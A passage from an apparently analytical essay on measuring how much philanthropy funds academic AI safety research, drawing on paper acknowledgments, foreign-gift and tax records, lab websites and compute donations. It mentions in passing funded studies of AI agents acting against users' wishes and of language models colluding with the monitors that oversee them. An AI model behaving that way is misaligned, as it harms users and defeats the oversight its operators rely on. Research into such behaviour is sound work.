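The other 24 authors have no funder listed next to their names, but someone was presumably paying them. Sara Hooker, for example, was at the AI company Cohere, and employees rarely acknowledge their salary as funding. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager list Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which received a large Open Philanthropy grant, though it may have come too late to pay for this paper. Still, the grant shows how a foundation can support a whole centre without being named beside the researchers who work there.

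### Whole and fractional counting

Using acknowledgments to count the papers each funder supported requires a rule for papers with several funders. Whole counting credits each funder with one full paper, while fractional counting divides one paper's credit among them.

Whole counting credits Open Philanthropy, NSF and Google with one paper each for *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The method is easy to apply and shows how many papers acknowledge a funder, but the totals add up to more than the number of papers. If 70 of 100 papers acknowledged a government, 40 a foundation and 20 a company, the shares would total 130%, so it would be wrong to say foundations funded 40% of the research.

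Fractional counting avoids this, but there are several ways to divide the credit. The simplest is to give each of the ten organisations in the acknowledgment a tenth, treating Stanford's two programmes as one. Another is to divide the credit equally among the nine authors with named support, then split each author's share among their funders. A third is to divide it among all 33 authors and leave the shares of the 24 without named support unassigned.

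| How the credit is divided | Philanthropy | Government | Universities | Companies | CIFAR | No funder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among ten funders | 30% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Equally among nine authors | 42% | 17% | 22% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| Equally among 33 authors | 11% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 73% |

Philanthropy's share of this paper ranges from 11% to 42%, depending on the method of calculation. Dividing by author instead of by funder raises the share because Open Philanthropy supported three authors and was the only funder named for two of them. Including the other 24 authors lowers it because their funding is unknown. Dividing by author seems fairer, but it requires an acknowledgment that identifies each funder's recipients by their initials, and few papers provide this. Without the initials, only an equal split among funders is possible.

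None of these percentages is a share of the money. Suppose a foundation gives a lab $1 million and NSF gives it $200,000, and the lab thanks both in all ten of its papers. Whole counting gives each funder ten papers and fractional counting gives each five, although the foundation supplied 83% of the money. If the foundation had instead paid $20,000 for one student's travel, it would still have received the same credit as NSF, which would overstate its share.

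The number of papers per dollar also varies. A foundation that pays one student's stipend may appear in all eight papers the student helps write over three years. Another might spend ten times as much on a large experiment that produces a single paper. Counting papers would make the first foundation look eight times as important.

The number of papers that name only philanthropic funders is a more useful measure of dependence. It still doesn't show how much money the funders gave, but it separates labs that have other funders from those that apparently don't.

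### Applying the method to AI safety papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of the funders that AI safety papers acknowledge, but much of the groundwork exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 1,780 AI safety papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares the field with AI ethics, and made their data public. They started with an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work, including preprints, from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. They collected papers up to July 9, 2025.

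Researchers measuring academic dependence on philanthropy would first have to remove papers from companies and independent nonprofits. One workable rule is to keep a paper if its first or last author was at a university, since in computer science the first author has usually done most of the work and the last often runs the lab. They would then need the published version of each paper, where there is one, because the preprint may not have a funding acknowledgment yet.

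A language model could extract funders' names, but they should be matched against a list made for AI safety. The list would include small regranters and pooled funds, and it would group Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving as one funder. The researchers should also record award numbers so they can look up the amounts of many government grants. If a regranter has disclosed its own funders, they could apply the first-payer or proportional rules described earlier.

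Researchers could sample papers instead of reading every one closely. If 40% of a random sample of 300 papers acknowledged a philanthropic funder, the margin of error would be only 5 or 6 percentage points. Papers with no funding acknowledgment would probably cause more uncertainty than the sampling, as the invented results below show.

| Funders named in the paper | Papers out of 300 |
|---|---|
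| Philanthropic funders only | 45 |
| Philanthropic and other funders | 75 |
| Other funders only | 90 |
| None | 90 |

In this example, 120 papers name a philanthropic funder, which is 40% of the whole sample or 57% of the papers that name any funder. If every paper that names no funder had undisclosed philanthropic money, the true figure would be 70% of the whole sample. Philanthropic funders are the only ones named in 45 papers, or 21% of those that name a funder. A newspaper could accurately report 21%, 40% or 57%, so the study would have to state what each percentage measures.

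Emailing the researchers who wrote the 90 papers would narrow the range. Even 40 replies would give some idea of whether the missing acknowledgments are due to university funding, a forgotten grant or a conference that didn't ask for them.

The choice of papers could still bias the result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew partly on prominent safety labs, which may be the ones philanthropic funders know best. A computer security group that studies attacks on AI agents with NSF money might never appear in the collection. The researchers could test this by calculating the results separately for the peer-reviewed papers and for those from the 35 labs and individuals. If philanthropy's share were much higher in the second group, the overall estimate would probably be too high for the field as a whole.

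## University gift reports and tax filings

Reports that universities and charities must file with the government may list donors who aren't acknowledged in any paper. Universities and charities can't omit information from these reports as freely as a foundation can from its own website, because omissions may bring a penalty. But US law requires far more information about foreign donors than about American ones, who supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

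### Foreign gifts

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, which dates from 1986, requires American universities to report gifts and contracts from any foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. Universities report every January and July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026), the statute requires only the total amount and the country when the source is a foreign person, company or charity. The university must add a date and a description if the money is "restricted or conditional". That term covers conditions about employing faculty, setting up centres or research programmes, selecting students, or limiting financial aid to students of a particular country, religion, sex, ethnic origin or political opinion.

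A foreign gift to set up an AI safety centre would meet that definition. The U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires the university to describe the subject at least in general terms, so "research" alone wouldn't be enough. A gift to an existing lab, for the professor to spend as she likes, might need no description, in which case anyone searching the public data for AI would miss it.

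The Department has collected the names of foreign donors since 2020, including those who want to stay anonymous to the public, but until summer 2026 it published only the names of foreign governments that made restricted gifts or contracts. The largest gift in the data is $146.5 million to Georgia Southern University in 2022, and the Congressional Research Service can describe the donor only as an individual or business in Germany.

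Section 117 filings don't show gifts from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are American. They could be more useful for identifying gifts from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian. If he gave $500,000 directly to an American university lab, the entry would show the university, the amount and Estonia as the source, and a reader who knew the field might guess that he was the donor. An award of that size from the UK AI Security Institute would also appear, as money from a foreign government, but it would be harder to pick out because England alone had 11,872 entries by February 2026.

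Paying in instalments can keep a gift out of the data. A gift counts when the university receives it, and universities don't combine gifts from different years. A foreign donor who gives $600,000 in three annual payments of $200,000 stays below the reporting threshold, as long as the donor has no other dealings with the university. A three-year research contract for the same $600,000 would count in full when signed.

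A university may still have to report a foreign gift that reaches it through an American charity, and it must make reasonable efforts to find out where such money came from. But if the donor has given up control over how the charity spends the money, the charity counts as the source. Vitalik Buterin, who is Canadian, gave a large sum to the Future of Life Institute, which has funded PhD fellowships. Assuming the institute controlled the money and chose the fellows, their universities would probably have no foreign gift to report.

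### The dispute over foreign donors' names

Section 117's reporting threshold is still $250,000, but the DETERRENT Act, which the House of Representatives passed in March 2025, would lower it to $50,000 for most foreign sources and to zero for countries such as China. The bill would also make universities keep a searchable public database of foreign gifts to, and contracts with, certain staff and faculty. This could link money to a lab, which current reports rarely do. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Recent Developments in Requirements for Disclosure of Foreign Funding by Universities* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the bill was with a Senate committee that had set no date for a vote.

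The executive branch moved faster. The Education Department opened a new reporting website in January 2026, and in February it agreed to have the State Department run much of the system. It then announced that it would publish the names of all foreign sources from earlier reports. The U.S. Department of Education's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026) records a narrower first step in July, when the Department planned to name only 92 entities on US government lists and identify the universities they had paid. The Department repeatedly postponed the wider release.

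Universities went to court in October, just before that release. Quinn (2026), in *The Legal Battle to Reveal Universities’ Foreign Funders*, reports that the Association of American Universities won a temporary order and then, in November, a preliminary injunction. Judge Tanya Chutkan read the statute as requiring only totals by country for these donors, not their identities. The case is ongoing.

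The disputed records cover up to $5.2 billion in foreign funding since 2020. Officials said organisations, rather than individuals, gave the vast majority of it (Christenson, 2026, *Education Department blocked from releasing list of foreign sources of funding*). If the Department eventually wins, researchers will be able to look up foreign donors to safety research by name. The records would still show the university and the amount, but often not which lab received the money.

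### Campus gift reports and university foundations

No federal law requires universities to publish the names of their American donors. Most universities publish an annual gift report, mainly to thank donors and encourage more giving. The University of California reports that private support averaged $3.199 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. The UC Berkeley Foundation's *Annual Report of Philanthropy 2023–24* (2024) is a condensed edition with letters from the chancellor and a vice chancellor, summary figures for the year, some featured gifts and a list of trustees. Unless it were featured, a gift to a small AI lab would appear only as part of the totals.

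Many public universities also receive gifts through a separate charity, usually called the university's foundation, which files its own tax return. Kindora's *University of California Berkeley Foundation*, a page of data from tax filings, lists the foundation's 2025 grants to the university in a single row, with the amount $426,943,385 and the purpose "SUPPORT EDUCATION". A $500,000 gift to a safety lab would be about 0.1% of that amount and couldn't be identified from the row.

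A public-records request can reveal more. State laws generally let anyone request documents from a public university. The California Legislature (2011) extended this to the foundations, which it described as legally separate from the university but integral to its mission, with an exception for certain information about donors. Under the text in Public.Law's *CA Educ Code Section 92956*, the exception doesn't cover a gift's amount or date, or the purpose and restrictions the donor set. The donor's name normally stays private, but the version on Counsel Stack includes an exception for some donors who give as part of a quid pro quo.

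A researcher could ask Berkeley's foundation for the date and purpose of every gift above $50,000 to a particular lab since 2020. The foundation might black out the donors' names. The researcher could still calculate how much of the lab's money came from gifts, but not how many donors gave them. The researcher would also need to send the request to the research office to cover sponsored awards.

Other states shield foundations more from records requests. Virginia's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that George Mason University's foundation was not a public body under the state's records law, after a student group sought the terms of gifts from donors including the Charles Koch Foundation. These laws generally don't cover private universities such as Stanford and MIT, which is a serious limit because so many AI safety researchers work at private universities.

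### Freedom of information in Britain

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers Oxford and Cambridge, along with other public bodies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under the Act, anyone can ask a university what a research group has received in donations, and the university normally has 20 working days to answer. Scotland has a similar law.

A university can withhold information it received in confidence, personal data, and details whose release would harm commercial interests. It can also refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of work. An individual's name may well stay secret on privacy grounds, but a foundation has no personal data of its own, so the university would need another reason to withhold its name.

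A request for donation records is much easier to answer if it is specific, such as one for all donations above £50,000 to one named institute in three named years. A request for "all donations for AI safety" can lead to a dispute over definitions and perhaps a refusal on cost grounds. Oxford and Cambridge colleges handle requests separately from their universities, so a fellowship paid through a college needs its own request.

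### What donors' tax returns show

American charities file public annual returns with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one person or family, files Form 990-PF. A public charity, which has wider support, usually files Form 990. Both forms list grants to other organisations. Public charities generally don't have to disclose their contributors' names, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, but this exemption doesn't cover private foundations. For public charities, the Treasury rule reproduced by CustomsMobile makes the size of each contribution public unless it would identify the donor.

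Multi-year awards are easier to date from Form 990-PF than from funders' own lists, because the form separates grants paid during the year from those approved for later payment. Outsiders can also use the form to check a funder's voluntary list. But the form usually lists the university or its foundation as the recipient, and the stated purpose can be too vague to identify a professor.

The returns also take a long time to appear, given how quickly the field's funding is growing. A foundation that uses the calendar year must file by mid-May for the year before and can get a six-month extension. A grant from January 2026 might therefore not appear on a return until November 2027, and the IRS then takes time to release the data. Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, warns that the information arrives a few years after the fact.

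### Limited liability companies and donor-advised funds

Rich donors can avoid these returns by giving through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary private company that can make grants, investments and political donations without filing a public list of grants. Some donors publish a list anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, took down an online database that covered several branches of its operation. A spokesperson told Kavate that few people used it.

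When a donor gives through several channels, the foundation's tax return shows only part of the total. In 2022 Michael Bloomberg's foundation reported $977 million in grants, which was 57% of the $1.7 billion his whole philanthropic operation distributed.

Donor-advised funds make it harder to trace money from donor to recipient. Each fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor puts in money, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later advises the sponsor on where to send it. The sponsor legally owns the money but almost always follows the advice. Its tax return lists the organisations it paid but not which account each payment came from. Google co-founder Larry Page's foundation files a 990-PF, but Kavate found that 99% of its grants in recent years had gone into donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show which organisations eventually received that money.

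AI safety money travels through several of these vehicles, so the first thing to find out is which organisation paid.

| Payer | Public return | Are its grants public? | Are its donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Form 990-PF | Yes | Yes |
| Schmidt Family Foundation | Form 990-PF | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Form 990 | Yes | Not usually |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a sponsor of donor-advised funds | Form 990 | Yes, but not by account | Not usually |
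| A donor's LLC | None | Only if it chooses | Only if it chooses |
| An individual, such as Tallinn giving directly | None | Only if he chooses | Not applicable |

Coefficient Giving is missing from the table because it mostly recommends grants that others pay. Kavate counts Good Ventures among the most open billionaire philanthropies, and its tax return is a useful check on its grant list. But some older papers thank the Open Philanthropy Project as an advised fund of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the Good Ventures return alone won't show every grant that Moskovitz and Tuna's adviser recommended. Similarly, Schmidt Sciences, which runs the Schmidts' AI safety programme, is separate from the Schmidt Family Foundation, so its awards may not appear on the family foundation's return.

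Manifund's Trace database includes the tax filings of the Future of Life Institute and the Lightcone Foundation. Filings show little about donors who give personally, which is one reason Tallinn's published list of his donations is valuable.

### Tracing an anonymous $500,000

In an invented example, Ines Marlow, an American software founder, wants to anonymously support an AI safety lab at a public university in California. In November 2025 she moves $500,000 of shares into a donor-advised fund at a charity called Harbour. In March 2026 she advises Harbour to send the money to the university's foundation for Professor Reyes's lab, "from an anonymous donor". The foundation passes it to the university, and the lab spends it over two years.

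| Record | What the public can find | Name attached |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow's personal tax return | Nothing, because it is confidential | None |
| Harbour's Form 990, money received | Part of total contributions, and perhaps the amount | Withheld |
| Harbour's Form 990, grants paid | A payment to the university's foundation, probably merged with other clients' gifts | Harbour |
| University foundation's Form 990 | Part of one huge transfer to the university | The foundation |
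| Section 117 data | Nothing, because Marlow is American | None |
| Campus gift report | Part of the year's total | None |
| National survey of university research spending | Part of "all other sources" for computer science, as the lab spends it | None |
| Public-records request | $500,000, March 2026, for Reyes's lab | Probably withheld |
| The lab's papers | "An anonymous donor", or nothing | None |

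Most of these records include the money, but none of the public ones name Marlow. Only the records request and possibly the papers connect the gift to the lab, and someone who didn't already suspect a gift would have little reason to make the request.

If Marlow used a private foundation instead, its 990-PF would list the payment to the university's foundation and name her as the private foundation's contributor. If she used an LLC, there would be no public return. If she were Estonian and gave through Harbour, universities could reasonably disagree about whether she or Harbour was the source of the gift. Harbour legally controls the money, which suggests that Harbour is the source, but the Education Department also expects a university to make a reasonable effort to identify an anonymous person who gives through a third party.

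The missing name matters most for measuring how concentrated the funding is. Suppose Reyes's lab also has $600,000 from a well-known foundation and $400,000 from the National Science Foundation. Someone unaware of Marlow's gift would put philanthropy's share at 60% instead of 73%. A records request would correct that. But if Marlow also financed the well-known foundation, one person would be paying for 73% of the lab, and the request would at best show two donors, one with 40% and the other with 33%.

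### Why the lack of known cases proves little

No secret gift to a university AI safety lab appears to have become public, but large anonymous gifts do occur elsewhere in the field. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, received about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from a donor it didn't name. The public knows about that gift because the institute chose to announce it. If a university lab didn't announce a $500,000 gift, the public record would contain roughly what the table above shows.

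Hidden gifts elsewhere have usually surfaced through leaks. Jeffrey Epstein gave MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter's review for the university. After senior administrators learned of his criminal conviction, they let the MIT Media Lab keep accepting his money as long as the gifts were small and he didn't publicise them. MIT's routine public filings would not have revealed this arrangement. It became a scandal in 2019 when a journalist obtained internal emails, and the full accounting followed.

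An estimate of philanthropy's share should include an allowance for gifts that may not appear in public records, though the allowance will be partly a guess. Gaps in the records aren't evidence that AI safety labs have secret donors. The known funders already publish a lot, and a professor who needs money usually has no reason to hide a respectable source.

### Privacy and disclosure

Some donors have understandable reasons for wanting anonymity. The American Council on Education told the Education Department that naming foreign donors could expose them to religious and other persecution. Chutkan made a similar point in October 2026 about donors in repressive countries, adding that names would probably stay online forever once published. Donors had also relied on a promise of anonymity. An American who funds AI safety faces milder risks, but might still want to avoid a political fight or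 many requests for money.

Donor anonymity can protect research, because a professor who doesn't know who funded her students can't slant her results to please that donor. But professors often know who the donor is even when the public doesn't. The donor can then still influence the lab, and outsiders won't know to look for it.

The people pressing for disclosure in the Section 117 case worry about foreign governments. Pro-Israel groups have filed briefs supporting it because they believe money from Qatar and China has fuelled antisemitism on campuses and threatened national security. For AI safety, the more ordinary concern is a conflict of interest. Marlow might own shares in a company whose models Reyes tests, and readers can't take that into account unless they know about it. Tax is another fair argument for disclosure, because a deduction on a $500,000 gift can save a rich donor well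 over $100,000, which the public in effect contributes.

Researchers can measure dependence without knowing every donor's name. California's rule makes a gift's amount, date, purpose and restrictions public but usually keeps the donor's identity confidential. If other states and private universities adopted it, researchers would have most of the data they need. A permanent code for each donor would also show which gifts came from the same donor. The codes would have to be the same at every university, and the field has so few large donors that some would be easy to identify even by code.

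## Lab websites, CVs and counts of funded professors

A lab's website sometimes names a donor whom tax filings don't identify. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, for example, thanks the "Pierre and Pamela Omidyar Fund" at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose tax return doesn't show which client's fund each payment came from.

Researchers decide what to post about their funding. They often name funders but seldom give amounts, and they may leave a funder's logo online for years after the money has run out. Lab websites and CVs are therefore a poor source for adding up dollars. They are better for estimating the proportion of a department's professors who have had money from a certain kind of funder, but many professors post nothing about funding, and the estimate depends heavily on what the person counting assumes about those professors.

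### What safety groups post

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, advertises doctoral studentships in technical AI governance on its home page but doesn't name a funder in the page's text. The funder's own record, Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, lists a March 2025 grant of £4,251,555 over four years (a little over £1 million a year) for a technical AI governance programme that supports graduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty. The grant probably pays for at least some of the studentships.

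Other groups show their funders as logos, which a program that collects text from hundreds of lab pages will miss. CSER's *Support us*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, appears to have done this in February 2025. The centre thanked its benefactors "amongst others", so the list was also incomplete.

Sharon Li, who works on safe and reliable AI at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, likewise thanks her sponsors in an image. The text of her home page is more useful because it dates some of her funding, including money from the US Navy's research office in June 2023 and a Google award in July 2025. In *Selected Awards and Honors*, Li gives the starting years of many more awards, but not their amounts or end dates. Her 2023 NSF CAREER award probably still supports the lab, since these awards normally last five years, but she may already have spent a 2022 Amazon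 award.

The text of Li's home page doesn't mention Schmidt Sciences, though the sponsor image may include its logo. The foundation's grantee page, *Sharon Li*, lists her in its AI safety programme. That page has no award date but lists her as an assistant professor, so the award probably predates her promotion in July 2025.

In *Coefficient Giving*, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute rather than a university, reports a $1,000,000 foundation grant for Maksym Andriushchenko's research on the safety of AI agents. A month after announcing the grant, the ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that Andriushchenko and two colleagues had also won two years of British government funding, enough to employ five researchers full-time. A count of philanthropically funded researchers would record him the same way if the foundation were his only funder.

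The British grant is also hard to classify. It comes from the Alignment Project, the pooled fund whose backers include OpenAI and several foundations. A strict count of researchers with company money might therefore include all three recipients, even though the institute credits the UK government in its announcement.

Endowments also make dependence harder to measure. In 2024, the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which studies the moral status of animals and AI systems, named both donors to its $6 million endowment. The Navigation Fund gave $5 million and Polaris Ventures gave $1 million. Universities typically spend 4% or 5% of an endowment each year, which would give the centre $240,000 to $300,000 a year indefinitely. The centre would keep that income even if neither donor gave again, so it depends much less on their future decisions than a lab with a three-year grant does.

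Fuller disclosure is possible. *Funding*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a group outside AI safety, names the centre's main donors and separates general operating support from project money. The centre promises nothing in return for general support, and for project money it agrees to study certain topics but doesn't promise particular results. The two categories roughly match universities' distinction between gifts and sponsored awards, so a reader can guess which office holds the records.

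The Tech Policy Lab's list has no dates, but its NSF entry includes an award number, IIS-1621492, which can be used to look up the amount in NSF's database. The first two digits of an NSF award number give the year, so this award dates from about 2016.

### Ohio State's news pages

Universities often announce grants on their news pages, sometimes with amounts that professors leave off their own sites. For example, two Ohio State announcements each include details missing from the other.

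TDAI's March 2026 recap puts Ohio State faculty's total funding from Coefficient Giving at more than $800,000 but doesn't name the recipients. Ohio State's *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (September 2025) names Sun as the recipient of two grants from the same funder but gives no amounts. One project studies how AI agents that operate a computer for a user can act against the user's wishes even when nobody has tried to trick them. The other studies weaknesses in language models, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to work out that "B is A".

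These projects fit two of the three topics in the March recap, unintended behaviour by agents and failures to generalise. The third topic, collusion between language models and the systems that monitor them, may belong to a later grant, which could have gone to Sun or to someone else. So Sun's projects quite likely received some of the $800,000, and perhaps most of it, but the exact amount is unclear.

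The recap gives the $500,000 and $92,364 awards only as examples of "multiple" awards from Schmidt Sciences, so the funder awarded the university at least $592,364. Comparing that sum with the $800,000 would compare part of one funder's support with all of the other's.

News pages can also show that a professor has more than one philanthropic funder. The University of Illinois' *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* shows that Kang has support from Schmidt Sciences as well as the $680,000 that Open Philanthropy listed under Kang's name. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* gives the amount and both recipients of a Coefficient Giving grant for making language models harder to manipulate. But universities rarely announce that a grant has ended, so these pages will show new funders but hardly any departures.

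### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used public web pages to count how many computer science professors had received money from large technology companies. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They argue that technology companies' funding of universities resembles the tobacco industry's, though they don't claim the companies intend to influence academics. Their search for ethics papers ended in April 2020, so the data are out of date, but the design would also work for philanthropic funders.

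They started with the computer science faculty lists of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and removed retired professors and anyone who wasn't in a tenure-track research post. This left 267 people. They then checked whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They recorded "yes", "no" or, if the professor's website had too little information, "unknown".

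Abdalla and Abdalla found 77 professors with company funding, 72 without it and 118 whose funding sources were unknown. They report that 52% of the professors with known funding sources (77 of 149) had received company money. Those 77 are 29% of all 267 professors. The 52% figure applies to the whole group only if company funding is as common among professors with unknown sources as among the rest.

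The true share is 29% if none of the 118 unknown professors ever had company money and 73% (195 out of 267) if all of them did. The table shows the range, calculated the same way, for each university and for two groups of faculty across all four.

| Faculty | Yes | No | Unknown | Lowest possible share | Share of those with known funding | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four universities | 77 | 72 | 118 | 29% | 52% | 73% |
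| Toronto | 17 | 15 | 30 | 27% | 53% | 76% |
| MIT | 22 | 14 | 30 | 33% | 61% | 79% |
| Stanford | 20 | 16 | 25 | 33% | 56% | 74% |
| Berkeley | 18 | 27 | 33 | 23% | 40% | 65% |
| AI faculty | 48 | 35 | 52 | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| AI ethics faculty | 19 | 14 | 16 | 39% | 58% | 71% |

MIT's 61% looks much higher than Berkeley's 40%, but the ranges overlap so much that Berkeley could have had the larger share.

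The study's most striking claim is that 58% of AI ethics faculty were looking to these companies for money. That is 19 of the 33 ethics professors whose funding was known, so reclassifying one person would change the figure by 3 percentage points. If none of the other 16 ethics professors had company funding, the share would be 19 of 49, or 39%, so the data don't establish that a majority had it. The study also counted professors as ethics faculty if they had written even one paper on ethics or the social effects of AI since 2015, whatever else they worked on.

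AI faculty as a whole had the same 58% share, so companies may have been funding AI researchers in general rather than ethicists in particular. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI faculty to check for this, but they put more weight on the contrast between ethicists and the whole department. Their worry about influence doesn't depend on that contrast, since a company could affect an ethicist's work without having singled out ethicists for funding.

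It's hard to know where the true figure falls between 29% and 73%. Professors who have won several company awards have more reason to post a CV, which would make 52% too high for the whole group. But some senior professors with decades of grants have only a bare web page, which would make it too low.

The range also depends on every "no" being correct. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that some professors may have left awards off their CVs, but treat published CVs as complete. If 10 of the 72 professors they marked "no" had unlisted company funding, the range would become 33% to 77%. Such errors seem plausible, because someone who read only the text of Li's page would miss Schmidt Sciences.

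### Why "ever funded" overstates current dependence

The study counts a professor who won a small Google award in 2009 as a "yes", the same as one whose whole lab currently runs on Google's money. It didn't record amounts, and funding counts no matter how long ago the professor received it.

The second problem gets worse as careers get longer. Suppose each professor has a 5% chance of winning a one-year company award in any given year. About 23% will have won at least one after five years, and 64% after 20 years, although only 5% hold an award at any one time. A department of senior professors would therefore look far more dependent on companies than a young department with the same current funding.

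Abdalla and Abdalla also tried a wider measure that added company funding during graduate school or a postdoc and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting. On this measure, 84% of professors with enough information had a financial tie, as did 32 of the 33 ethics professors. The number of unknowns rose only from 118 to 119, apparently because the professors whose funding was unknown also posted little about the rest of their careers.

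The wider measure can be a poor guide to who pays for someone's research. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google, which would make him a "yes". But most of his funding came from the Canadian government, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

Abdalla and Abdalla are interested in whether repeated friendly contact with companies shapes how academics think, so past ties are relevant to them. They say they aren't suggesting that graduate funding consciously biases a professor ten years later. For measuring dependence, it is more useful to know whether the professor would have to cut staff or projects if the funder left now.

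### Repeating the count for AI safety professors

Repeating this for philanthropic funding would first require a list of safety professors. The Future of Life Institute publishes profiles, such as *Sharon Li*, in which academics explain their interest in existential safety. These would be an easy starting point, but the institute is itself a funder, so a list built from them would probably favour professors who already know philanthropic funders. Adding university authors from a broad collection of safety papers would help reduce this bias.

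The count would also need rules about which money to include. *Peter Henderson receives grant from Schmidt Sciences to accelerate humanities research* (Saxon, 2026) reports an award to a Princeton computer scientist from a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work. Searching for the foundation's name would wrongly add this award to the safety total. Li's 2025 fellowship from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation is philanthropic money for a promising young scientist rather than for safety research in particular, but it could easily pay for safety work.

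To measure current dependence, researchers should count only awards active in a recent period, such as the past 12 months. They should also record whether each professor has any other outside funder. Two people should classify each professor separately and compare answers, since a vague sponsor list could lead one to choose "no" and the other "unknown".

A "no" should require evidence. The Crockett Lab, a psychology group at Princeton, states that it doesn't accept research funding from the technology industry, which is a much better reason to write "no" than a CV without company names. But that statement wouldn't be enough to write "no" for philanthropic funding, because it doesn't specify whether the lab would take money from a foundation built on a technology fortune.

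Funders' lists could resolve some of the unknowns. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $14,459,002 in April 2022 for a group of projects and names recipients such as David Bau of Northeastern and Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia. This may be the Open Philanthropy support that Bau acknowledged, without a grant title, in the AI governance paper discussed earlier. But to count a 2022 award as current funding, the researchers would need to find out when it ends.

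The invented example below shows how the range might narrow for 120 safety professors, using philanthropic money active in the past year.

| Evidence | Yes | No | Unknown | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pages and CVs | 50 | 20 | 50 | 42% | 83% |
| Plus funders' grant lists | 70 | 20 | 30 | 58% | 83% |
| Plus email replies from 18 professors | 73 | 35 | 12 | 61% | 71% |

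Grant lists raise the minimum possible share of professors with philanthropic funding but don't lower the maximum, because the lists are too incomplete to show that a professor has none. In most cases only the professors can confirm that they have none, so a short email may be more useful than another week of searching databases.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) catalogues the field using public sources. For many research topics, it estimates the number of full-time staff and lists known funders. For example, it estimates that 10 to 50 people work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general, and lists Coefficient Giving as a funder. The catalogue is organised by topic and includes companies and nonprofits, so it doesn't give the proportion of professors with philanthropic money. Coefficient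 Giving also paid for the review, which is a possible conflict of interest when using it to study Coefficient Giving's importance.

Abdalla and Abdalla say missing information was their biggest obstacle, and propose that universities or governments require every researcher to post complete funding details online. Disclosing amounts might meet resistance, since some donors and companies prefer to keep them private. A list of funders with start and end dates would be easier to agree on, and would be enough to count the professors who are funded now rather than all those who have ever been funded.

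## Compute, model access and company sponsorship

A company can support a safety lab with cash, free use of computer chips or an AI model, or the loan of an engineer. In-kind support rarely has an agreed price, and the price a researcher assigns to it can change philanthropy's measured share of a lab's resources by more than 20 percentage points. Some of the largest new charitable funders also hold shares in AI companies, which makes it hard to separate industry money from philanthropy.

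### How in-kind support works

Experiments on language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that do many calculations at once. A lab without enough GPUs can ask for an account on someone else's cluster, a group of connected machines whose owner divides the time among users. It can also get cloud credits, which pay for rented machines, or API credits, which pay for requests to a company's model. Credits usually expire, so a lab that receives $50,000 in credits and uses $20,000 has had at most $20,000 of support.

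Access to a model can matter more than credits. An ordinary customer sends text and reads the reply. A company can also let chosen researchers test a model before its release, retrain it on their own data, or use a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. That last version would be very useful to a lab studying whether safety training removes a dangerous ability or only hides it, and the lab couldn't use a grant to buy it elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are good enough for many experiments, but studying one company's newest system still requires access from that company.

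Staff time is the hardest kind of company support to detect. If an engineer who earns $300,000 a year spends two days a week on a university lab's project, the company contributes about $120,000 a year in salary. The university's accounts would not include this contribution, though the engineer may well be listed as a co-author.

### Shared clusters and researcher-access programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, opened a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs to outside safety researchers in 2023, free of charge. Running nonstop, the cluster would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. Specialist providers have rented out A100s for little more than $1 an hour, while big cloud companies have charged around $4. A year of the cluster's time could therefore be worth $2.2 million to $9 million.

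Papers often acknowledge the cluster by name, so acknowledgments are the best public record of who used it, but they don't include the number of hours. Open Philanthropy's grant list shows more than $9 million in general support for the Center in 2022 and 2023. That money could pay for anything the Center did, and the list doesn't name the labs that used the cluster. The Center was in effect a regranter that gave out computing time instead of cash. A foundation's grant for a university to buy its own computing, such as the one Good Ventures made to Berkeley in May 2025, is much easier to trace because it has a recipient and an amount.

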